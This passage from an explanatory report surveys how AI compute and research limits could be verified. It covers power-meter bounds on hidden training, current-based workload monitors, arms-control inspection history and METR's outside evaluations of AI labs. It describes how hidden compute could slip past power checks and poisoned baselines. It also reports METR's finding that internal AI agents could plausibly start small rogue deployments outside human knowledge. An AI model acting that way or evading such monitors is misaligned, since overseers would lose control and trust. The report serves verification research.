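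They also concede that the gateway monitors only what enters and leaves, so it would make a secretly trained model hard to remove but would not directly detect the training. They add that the gateway is useful only if the guards can make sure data cannot leave the building any other way.

### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter should limit how much undeclared work can be hidden in a building, even if the results never leave. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tight that limit is. Their measure, β, is the largest amount of hidden computing that the power readings cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. (Less precise number formats are faster and use less energy.) A β of 0.1 means up to a tenth of the machine's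 capacity could be doing hidden work. β can exceed 1 if the hidden work uses a faster format than the declared work.

Hidden work needs both energy and time. If the declared work takes up a fraction h of the machine's capacity, β is the smaller of

energy limit: h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b

time limit: (1 − h) × γ

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation might have used, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation might have used. The term b allows for uncertainty about idling and other overheads, and γ is how many times faster the hidden work's format is.

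On an A100 chip, a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden one could use as little as 0.51. The overhead term was 0.26, and the fastest format was twice as fast as the declared one. The operator has the most room to cheat when declared work takes up 42 per cent of capacity:

energy limit: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

time limit: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

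A verifier with only a power meter and the declared number format cannot rule out hidden work greater than the machine's entire declared capacity. The verifier must allow for the declared work having used a lot of energy. If it actually used little, the operator could have used the rest for hidden work.

The table shows how β falls as the verifier adds checks and assumptions. The last column applies each value to a data centre with 100,000 A100 chips, which could perform about 10²⁷ operations a year.

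| What the verifier adds | What the operator reveals | β | Time needed to hide 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power meter and a check of the number format | Power use and number format | 1.16 | 1 month |
| Re-running the declared work under known conditions | Code and data, clock speed and memory use | 0.34 | 3½ months |
| An assumption that hidden work resembles part of a real language model | Nothing more | 0.071 | 17 months |
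| An assumption that the chip never goes cold | Nothing more | 0.059 | 21 months |

The verifier can re-run the declared work to find out how much energy that work should have used. This reduces the uncertainty from 1.09 picojoules per operation to about 0.05, an assumed allowance for differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's. If the chips came from different makers and the gap were 0.2, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

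For the re-run, the verifier also needs to know the clock speed of the operator's chips, because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which uses more energy per operation. Without that knowledge, β stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say no verifier can reliably observe the clock speed today, though an antenna beside the machine might eventually make this possible.

The amount of work that could be hidden drops again under more realistic assumptions about that work. The figure of 0.51 picojoules came from multiplying zeros, which uses little energy but computes nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues also measured two versions of a transformer block, the unit that a language model repeats many times, and found that they used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. If hidden work uses that much, the same spare energy is enough for only a fifth as many operations. Finally, a chip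 that is busy throughout the period cannot have the low idle power of a cold one, which narrows the uncertainty about overheads from 41.2 watts to 31.3.

The operator's information accounts for the fall from 1.16 to 0.34, and assumptions about the cheater account for the rest. If someone found a useful kind of hidden work that used as little power as multiplying zeros, β would go back up to 0.28 even with the assumption about a warm chip. This matters for the claim about 10²⁶ operations in a year, because only the last two rows of the table rule out a hidden run of that size. The operator would also have to let the verifier's computers run its code and data, which a rival state would probably accept only in something like Cankaya's audit room.

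The true value for a power meter and number format lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Kimpson and colleagues showed that hidden work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity could pass the power check, and the value would be 1.16 if every uncertainty favoured the cheater at once. They measured only A100 chips, used the chips' own energy counters instead of an outside meter, and could not control the clock speed. The last column of the table relies on the assumption that the result for one chip scales to a whole data centre, which they haven't shown.

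### Checking that work matches its declaration

Power measurements may do better at showing what kind of work is running than how much. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded the current while the chip answered queries or sat idle. Software modelled the current from this declared work and flagged anything that didn't match. It detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among the queries, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours of declared work.

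The monitoring software needs honest recordings of the declared work, but no examples of cheating. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier makes those recordings, the monitor can later miss hidden training. Template tests for warheads have the same weakness, since the trusted example could be a fake. Kimpson suggests testing the monitor with known training runs, but found that a damaged monitor could pass an easy test and still miss better-hidden work.

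The experiment used a single chip and a tiny model with 168 million weights, and the simulated cheater did not adapt to the monitor. A real data centre would run many kinds of work, and the verifier would need recordings of all of them. Raw readings may also be too sensitive to release, because other researchers have worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. The monitoring software might therefore have to run on site and send out only alarms.

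### Restricting research

A treaty might also forbid research into more powerful AI, since better methods let a developer do more with the same chips. Such a ban is much harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Baker and colleagues' layers are designed for work that uses thousands of chips for months, so they could easily miss research on that scale.

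Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms. Eight deal with secret projects, 12 with organisations known to have the relevant skills, five with the use of known chips, and three with stopping the spread of dangerous knowledge and AI systems. Five of the 28, such as public statements by national leaders, would encourage or help compliance without verifying it.

A verifier needs to know the location and number of chips to count them, but to check research it might need to see source code, experiment logs, research plans, training data, the questions people ask AI models and what employees do on their work computers. Scher suggests that AI software could do most of the reading and report only suspected violations. It would still be hard to prove that the software had received all the code and that nobody had fooled it.

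One of the more promising mechanisms requires less disclosure. Software would review the code for every large training run in known data centres and check for methods that nobody has published or declared. A secret team may be able to invent a new method with a few chips, but it needs a large data centre to train a powerful model with it. The verifier could therefore catch the use of forbidden research without having seen the research.

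That fails if the team also has a large secret data centre, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are probably the best defence. But if AI systems took over most of the research, a secret project could manage with a handful of human staff, so fewer people would be able to expose it or inform intelligence agencies.

Scher's ranking of the mechanisms is informal, and many of the chip-monitoring mechanisms still need substantial research. Scher is uncertain how easily states could verify such a ban, and warns that some of the mechanisms could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower programmes carry little of that risk, but software that monitors everything a researcher types could be as useful to a repressive government as to an inspector.

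## What arms inspectors have been allowed to see in practice

No state has yet tried a design like Cankaya's on a rival's data centres, but inspectors have decades of experience at missile factories, chemical plants and nuclear sites. In that time, some hosts objected, some equipment stood idle and some treaties collapsed. The rules their governments agreed specify, often to the centimetre and the hour, how much an inspector needed to see.

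### An X-ray of two strips

At Votkinsk, American inspectors had to make sure that no banned SS-20 left the factory disguised as a permitted SS-25. They patrolled a fence 4.7 kilometres long and watched one road and one railway line. The detailed rules are in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the Federation of American Scientists has published. The two governments signed it in December 1989, two years after the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

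Railcars shorter than 14 metres could leave freely, because they were too short to hold an SS-20, even one without its front section. If the Soviet side said a longer railcar held no missile, the inspectors could look inside. If it declared a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20, the inspectors could measure the missile's canister and X-ray part of the contents with a machine called CargoScan. The treaty also let them weigh vehicles, but the two governments agreed not to use that provision.

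Inspectors could X-ray only two narrow strips, along the top and bottom edges of the missile's second stage. Each strip covered the stage's 307-centimetre cylinder plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. Inspectors were not allowed to image anything within 69.5 centimetres of the missile's centre line. The strips showed both ends of the cylinder, so inspectors could measure its length. Each pixel covered 7.2 millimetres, so the 20-centimetre difference between the two missiles would span about 28 pixels.

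The host had several ways to enforce those limits:

1. It marked the outside of the railcar to show where the inspectors should turn the beam on and off, and told them how high to set the detectors. It could also shield the forbidden parts of the missile.
2. It attached small radiation sensors to the railcar, inside and outside the permitted area, after both sides had checked that they read zero.
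3. The inspectors pulled the railcar past the beam while the host used its own equipment to monitor the beam's power and timing.
4. Both sides read the sensors. If the image covered too much, the inspectors had to erase it while the host watched, then try again.
5. An inspector and an escort signed two paper copies of the image.

This was simpler than an information barrier. The inspectors saw the actual picture, but the host controlled where the beam went, and the beam's path is much easier to check than what a computer does with secret data. The rules also let a railcar leave without a scan if the inspectors couldn't repair a faulty scanner within four hours, but if the host had caused the fault, the railcar had to wait.

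### The scanner dispute of 1990

The inspectors worked at the gate for 20 months before they could use CargoScan. In the meantime, they measured canisters from the outside and chose up to eight a year to open. In late February 1990, with the scanner installed, Soviet officials objected to its data storage, operating procedures and safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990), the officials wanted to be sure the scanner would not photograph more of the missile than it needed to.

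On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out, and the Soviet side would not move it to the scanner. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides agreed to park it in a building in the American compound, under constant American watch, while their governments discussed the problem. It stayed there until 9 March, when Soviet officials announced that it was leaving. They opened the missile's canister at the American commander's request, but two more missiles then left without a scan.

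The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days working out changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the Americans could image. The scanner was in use by the end of March.

The dispute was easier to settle because the two sides had already agreed on what the image should contain, and because opening a canister could answer the same question if the scan did not. But neither scanning nor opening canisters could detect a missile that never came through the gate. The same month, it emerged that East Germany had 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, which the treaty also banned. The Soviet government replied that it had handed them over before the treaty took effect.

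### Counting neutrons outside a canister

The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to house SS-25s, and the United States worried that an SS-25 canister in the field could hide an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring fast neutrons outside the canister.

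In the summer of 1989, an American team measured two missiles of each type, then had one canister of each type opened to confirm what was inside. This solved the problem of obtaining a trusted example, which later arose in the warhead experiments. On later visits, inspectors took readings at up to ten points beside a canister and four along its top. If every reading was within 50 per cent of the SS-25 benchmark, the missile passed. Otherwise the host had to open the canister. Even if every missile passed, the inspectors could choose one canister to open.

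A tolerance of 50 per cent would be far too loose to detect a small change in a warhead, but it could help inspectors tell three warheads from one. If three gave off about three times as many neutrons as one, some readings could be up to 200 per cent above the benchmark. Because the question was so coarse, the Soviet Union could share the readings without an information barrier. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that AI inspectors have no comparable physical measurement to rely on.

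### Taking a missile apart behind a fence

In *managed access*, the host may cover, remove or restrict access to sensitive items as long as it answers the compliance question some other way. The INF rules for checking the SS-20's declared weight and dimensions are an example. Inspectors needed to measure the missile's separate stages, but the Soviet Union did not want them to watch its crew take the missile apart.

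The inspectors chose a missile and followed it to a fenced enclosure. They checked that the enclosure contained no other missiles or parts that could distort the results, then stayed outside and watched the fence while the crew worked. When they came back in, they measured and weighed the stages. The weights of the canister and the two stages had to add up to the weight of the loaded canister, to within two tonnes. If they didn't, the inspectors could ask for another missile.

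At its own monitored factory in Magna, Utah, the United States opened shipping containers instead of having the Soviet inspectors X-ray them, and let the inspectors look at the rocket stages and measure them with a tape. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Soviet team had four television cameras and a striped measuring pole, while the Americans at Votkinsk had 28 cameras and an infrared scanner. Both teams were checking whether objects were big enough to be banned missiles, and they could often do that with a measuring pole.

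### The end of the INF Treaty

In the first three years of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out all 60 of the short-notice inspections they were allowed. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. This is good evidence that they destroyed the missiles they had declared, but weaker evidence about undeclared missiles.

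Inspection rights lasted until 2001, but the treaty had no end date. It collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile and Russia made accusations of its own. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) blame the collapse partly on the two governments' failure to make full use of the treaty's confidential commission. They argue that compliance disputes become much harder to resolve once public, because governments then find it hard to change their positions.

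The 1990 dispute only partly supports their advice. It was about how to operate a machine, and both sides wanted the treaty to survive. A confidential meeting is much less likely to help if one side has built a banned weapon and intends to keep it. By 2019 the commission also had no inspections to draw on, because the right to conduct them had expired 18 years earlier.

### From missile telemetry to covered warheads

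The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), in force from 1994 to 2009, limited long-range missiles and bombers and the warheads they could carry. The treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, based on the most it had carried in flight tests, and inspectors did not establish how many each missile actually had. Telemetry from those tests helped establish the assigned number, so the treaty required both sides to share nearly all of it.

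This method revealed a lot about missile performance but still produced a poor count of warheads. In July 2009, it gave a total of more than 5,900 deployed U.S. warheads, when the Pentagon said the real number was below 2,200.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted the ones on each missile directly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) compares the two systems:

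| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads counted per missile | Number assigned to its type | Number actually on it |
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Sites open to American inspectors | About 70 | 35 |
| Telemetry shared | Nearly all flight tests | Up to five launches a year |
| Monitoring at Votkinsk | Inspectors always at the gate | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |

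Ten of the 18 yearly inspections under New START were at bases with deployed weapons. The host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and they chose one missile to check. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere, but the inspectors had to be able to count them. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that each vehicle can hold only one warhead.

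New START inspectors did not need to prove that a real warhead was under each cover, because a dummy would have counted towards the host's own limit and the host had nothing to gain by adding one. The treaty therefore avoided the problem that the neutron experiments were trying to solve. A treaty that requires states to dismantle warheads can't avoid it, because a state could hand over dummies and keep the real ones.

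New START didn't count every warhead. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20, because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers. It also didn't track warheads in storage.

### How data and inspections worked together

The two countries exchanged lists of their weapons every six months and notified each other of movements in between. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. If an inspector found a missile somewhere other than the location recorded in the database, the inspected party had to explain why. A missile with no identifier would have been evidence of a hidden stock.

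A few inspections could then check a large declaration. Suppose a country has 400 deployed missiles and has put extra warheads on 40 of them (the numbers are invented). If inspectors choose ten different missiles at random each year, they have about a 66 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 40 in one year, and about an 88 per cent chance over two years. If only five missiles have extra warheads, the chance in one year is about 12 per cent.

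The United States wanted to keep permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory, but Russia refused, so American satellites had to follow missiles after they left. In 2010, before either side had made an inspection under the new system, the Union of Concerned Scientists predicted that it would give the same confidence as the old one despite the loss of permanent monitoring.

Each country carried out all 18 inspections it was allowed in 2011, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* reports that the two countries had carried out a combined 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications by early 2021. The inspection total is close to the maximum possible, given that inspections stopped in the spring of 2020.

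### What the United States could still tell without inspections

The inspections stopped because of the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, Russia turned back an American team. In January 2023, the State Department declared that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections. Russia suspended its participation the next month and stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry. That June, the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas and withheld its own telemetry, but it kept notifying Russia of missile launches, as The Washington Times (2023) reported.

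American officials still had to judge whether Russia was keeping to the limit of 1,550 warheads. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, at the end of 2022 they thought it probably was, and they thought any earlier excess had been too small to matter militarily. In their report on 2024, they said Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this judgement rested on satellites and other national means.

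The United States could therefore still rule out a large violation to its own satisfaction, but it could no longer tell whether a small one had occurred. Its confidence probably came partly from nine years of earlier inspections and data, which become less useful as forces change. Nobody outside the two governments can check how accurate the American estimates were.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification, but the United States never formally replied. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that President Trump wanted a new and better treaty instead. On 11 February, the Russian foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. According to press reports, negotiators had also discussed an informal six-month arrangement.

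American officials wanted a future treaty to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range ones, and to address China's growing arsenal. A limit on all of Russia's warheads would have to include those in storage, where inspectors can't count covered cones on a missile. The Federation of American Scientists thinks on-site inspections are implausible for now and suggests that states cooperate to make their launchers and bombers easier to monitor by satellite. That could work for launchers, but satellite images can't show how many warheads are in a bunker.

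### Managed access at a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons everywhere, so inspectors must visit ordinary chemical companies as well as military sites. Member states declare their relevant plants and stocks to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check the declarations. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a *challenge inspection* of any site in that country, declared or not.

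The convention's Verification Annex sets out the procedure:

1. The OPCW tells the host which site it will inspect at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. The organisation's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it.
2. The host and the team agree on a boundary around the site. The host starts recording vehicles that leave, and inspectors can then monitor the exits themselves.
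3. The host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. The two sides negotiate how much the inspectors can see.
4. The host can remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random, or in exceptional cases let only one of them into a sensitive area.
5. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern another way.
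6. The team reports its findings and how well the host cooperated.

Suppose inspectors suspect that a pesticide company is making nerve agent in a closed workshop. The company could cover its control panels and remove its customer files, then let one inspector take a sample from a pipe. If it refused even that, it would have to offer other convincing evidence, and the inspectors would record the refusal in their report.

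A wait of up to 108 hours gives a cheater time to clean up. Exit monitoring makes it harder to drive evidence away, and chemical traces can be difficult to remove completely, but the delay is still a concession to secrecy. It would be a much larger concession in a data centre, where an operator could delete files in minutes.

### A chemical test with a short memory

A full analysis of a sample could reveal a company's ingredients or production method, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host limit the analysis to checking for listed chemicals and their breakdown products. The OPCW's portable instrument can run in a "blinded" mode. Its software then compares the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches. The blinded mode is a working information barrier, though for trade secrets rather than bomb designs.

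The instrument can miss a poison that is not in its library. The convention's lists did not include the Novichok family of nerve agents until 2020, two years after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury. The convention's ban already covered them, because it applies to any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon. A narrower list lets the host reveal less, but it also makes it easier for a cheater to choose a chemical that isn't on it.

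Confidentiality rules also cover information that leaves the plant. The OPCW grades documents by sensitivity, and its staff must keep secrets for five years after they leave the organization. A special commission can hear disputes over breaches.

The OPCW's secrets have still attracted spies and leakers. In 2018, the Dutch government expelled four Russian intelligence officers it had caught beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for hacking its wireless network. The next year, internal documents about a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma became public, and an OPCW inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. That leak concerned a disagreement over evidence, not a company's secrets. Rules that protect a host can also keep the public from seeing how inspectors reached their conclusion.

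### The inspection nobody asked for

No state requested a challenge inspection in the first quarter-century of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Member states finished destroying all their declared chemical weapons in 2023, and inspectors verified the destruction. Syria declared a stockpile for destruction after joining in 2013, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Verifying the declared stockpile had not established that Syria had no other chemical weapons.

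Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states have tended not to request these inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. That fits Syria, which had Russian support, but it can't be the whole explanation, because an ally can block an inspection only if three-quarters of the council agrees. A state may also worry that inspectors will find nothing, that the request will expose its intelligence sources, or that the other side will request an inspection in return.

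The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some violations. But nobody knows how well the managed-access rules would work against a government with something to hide, since no such government has had to follow them. The United States has also limited inspections through its 1998 law implementing the convention, which lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security and forbids sending samples to foreign laboratories.

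### Accounting for nuclear material

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. It has to check both that the nuclear material a state declared is still there and in peaceful use, and that the state has no undeclared material.

To check declared material, inspectors compare the plant's records with their own measurements:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

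For example, a plant might start with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receive 8,000, ship 7,900 and have 592 left. That leaves 8 kilograms unaccounted for, the agency's threshold for a possible bomb. But if the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the 8,000 kilograms received, it is 80 kilograms, ten times the shortfall. Inspectors could not distinguish a theft from ordinary error using the accounts alone.

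The agency therefore also uses seals and cameras. An inspector can measure a container's contents once, seal it, and later check that nobody has opened it. If the seal is intact, the inspector doesn't need to measure the contents again and learns nothing new about them. Cameras record movements between visits. They reveal more than seals do, but inspectors can aim them at a storage pool or doorway and keep the production equipment out of view.

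The standard safeguards agreement has two more protections for sensitive plants. A state can ask the agency to study particularly sensitive designs on its premises instead of taking copies away. It can also ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially secret step in a process. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves the area without learning what happens inside. Cankaya's network gateway applies a similar idea to data.

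### Looking for what a state did not declare

Even good accounts of a state's nuclear material can't reveal a plant that the state has left out of them. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency began asking for wider access. In 1997, its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing agreements. A state that does so must report more of its nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. The notice can be as short as two hours at a nuclear site the inspectors are already visiting.

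States can request managed access under the protocol to protect commercial secrets or information that could help others build weapons. But these arrangements can't stop the agency from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If inspectors decide they haven't seen enough under the protections the state chose, they can report this to the agency's Board of Governors, which can refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

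Small samples allowed inspectors in North Korea to detect a false declaration, but not to find out how much plutonium was missing. In 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency's analysis of samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to visit two sites where it suspected there was waste from the undeclared work. North Korea refused, and the dispute went to the Security Council.

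After giving up its nuclear weapons, South Africa granted inspectors access "any time, anywhere". Mayhew and colleagues say this let the inspectors reconstruct the old programme and confirm that it had ended. A state with an active military programme would usually accept far less disclosure, but South Africa had fewer weapons secrets left to protect and wanted other countries to believe that it had disarmed.

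### Who reads the inspectors' findings

The safeguards agreement forbids the agency from passing on what it learns, with narrow exceptions. The agency can give specific information to its board and to staff who need it, and it can publish summarized information about nuclear material if the states concerned agree. Other countries therefore usually receive a conclusion about whether a state has kept its promises, but little of the evidence behind it.

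The agency's record of no proven leaks, which Baker quoted, is encouraging for companies worried about careless inspectors, but it wouldn't include a theft that nobody noticed. The agency's restricted reports to its board on Iran have often reached journalists within hours, because dozens of governments receive them. An organisation can protect a plant's blueprints fairly well but be much less able to keep a report confidential when many governments want to use it.

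### Comparing how intrusive treaties have been

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) compares these systems using a database of arms agreements, scoring 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for "verification intensity". The work was done at a two-day event run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026. The score combines six features: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of access, whether inspections happen automatically, how many stages of a weapon's life they cover, the independence of the inspectors, and provisions for monitoring by satellites and other national means. The first two have the most weight.

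| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, scored low even though the weapons it bans could kill huge numbers of people. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar forces and similar reasons to demand strict checks from each other, which made it easier for them to agree on intrusive treaties.

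The scores rate treaties as written, so a right that no state uses can still add to a treaty's total. New START gets 56.84 although nobody carried out an inspection in its last five years. Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves. Their online tool lets readers change them, but no choice of weights would make the score a probability of detection.

Two other teams studied 99 verification mechanisms in the same database. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, found that the parties themselves did the inspecting in 58 of 61 cases in two-party agreements, but in only 53 per cent of cases in agreements with more members. International bodies usually had access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other tended to look more closely at particular items. An IAEA inspector walking through a nuclear site is an example of the first, and a New START inspector counting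 the cones on one missile is an example of the second.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states did when inspecting each other. They recommend remote monitoring as the main way to monitor AI computing, with inspections as a backup. But the difference may partly reflect what these bodies monitor. A camera can watch a pool of spent nuclear fuel for months, but states are unlikely to allow one on a military base.

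The samples are also small and less independent than they look. Many of the two-party mechanisms come from a few American agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia, whose negotiators copied what had worked before. The teams also count the agreements differently, with Andersson Sundén and colleagues giving 33 and the others 31.

### The treaties that never existed

Baker's review of nuclear agreements found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems, including those under the INF Treaty, START I, New START and the IAEA's Additional Protocol. These systems detected the few serious violations that parties are known to have attempted. Weaker systems did worse, and the IAEA's inspections before the Additional Protocol repeatedly missed undeclared facilities.

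That record probably makes inspection look easier than it is. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states sign a treaty with inspections only when they can check compliance without exposing too much. If so, the treaties we can study are the ones whose secrets were easiest to protect. Their success rate is a guide to AI only if AI's secrets are as easy to separate from evidence of compliance.

Negotiators also select what inspectors check under a treaty. New START's negotiators left stored warheads out of the count, and the INF Treaty's inspectors never entered the Votkinsk factory. Inspectors did well partly because negotiators had given them questions they could answer with a tape measure or a neutron detector, or by counting covered cones.

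Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years drafting an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheaters and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The convention still has no inspectors, so there is no record of how well they would have kept those secrets.

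## What outside evaluators of AI companies have seen and published

Some AI companies have let outside evaluators read their internal records. The company and the evaluator negotiate what the evaluator will see and how much of it the public can read. Much of the published experience comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems. METR is a verifier rather than an overseer, because it can publish what it finds but can't order a company to change anything.

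METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though the companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. The companies therefore have little financial leverage over it, but it can't do this work if they stop inviting it.

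### Four companies in one public report

METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and published the results that May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

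Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Each also told METR in confidence what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

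METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts METR could repeat, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but could not veto it. METR calls the lack of a veto a meaningful improvement because some earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval.

The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR therefore put a *redaction summary statement* at the top of the report, telling readers that, apart from cases noted in the text, no company had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. The statement reveals very little about the missing material beyond whether it mattered, and readers have to trust METR's judgement on that. METR acknowledges that it mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant. Companies also removed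 some interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not mark where.

A company could also withdraw from the pilot without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information. If five companies had started and one had withdrawn after reading a damaging private report, the public would have seen a report on four companies and would not have known about the fifth. There is no evidence that this happened, but these terms would have kept any such evidence from the public.

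METR says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and objected to relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

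It is ordinary caution for an evaluator to leave out a claim it can't defend. The public loses more when the evaluator avoids comparing companies, because a finding about four companies together can reveal a problem but doesn't show which company has it. A regulator or customer would have learned little about which company had the weakest monitoring. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what evaluators and the public receive.

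### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large assessment examined one company, Anthropic, in more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. If AI makes AI research much faster, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training measurements, computing power figures, its own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for future models. A sealed evaluation like Google's double-blind pilot could not have replaced this work, because METR had to read records and ask people what they meant.

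The main benchmark measure in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

| What METR estimated | Central estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times |
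| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8; other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same growth when the analysis includes other developers' models | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Substantial |

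A rate of 1.9 times means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two years at the old pace. To illustrate the last row roughly, if the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the rate would have been about 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

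The first row is a judgement that most of the team shared, not a calculation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the confidence interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR found that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

METR also explained how it could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and further automation of research could push them higher.

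### Which secrets changed the answer

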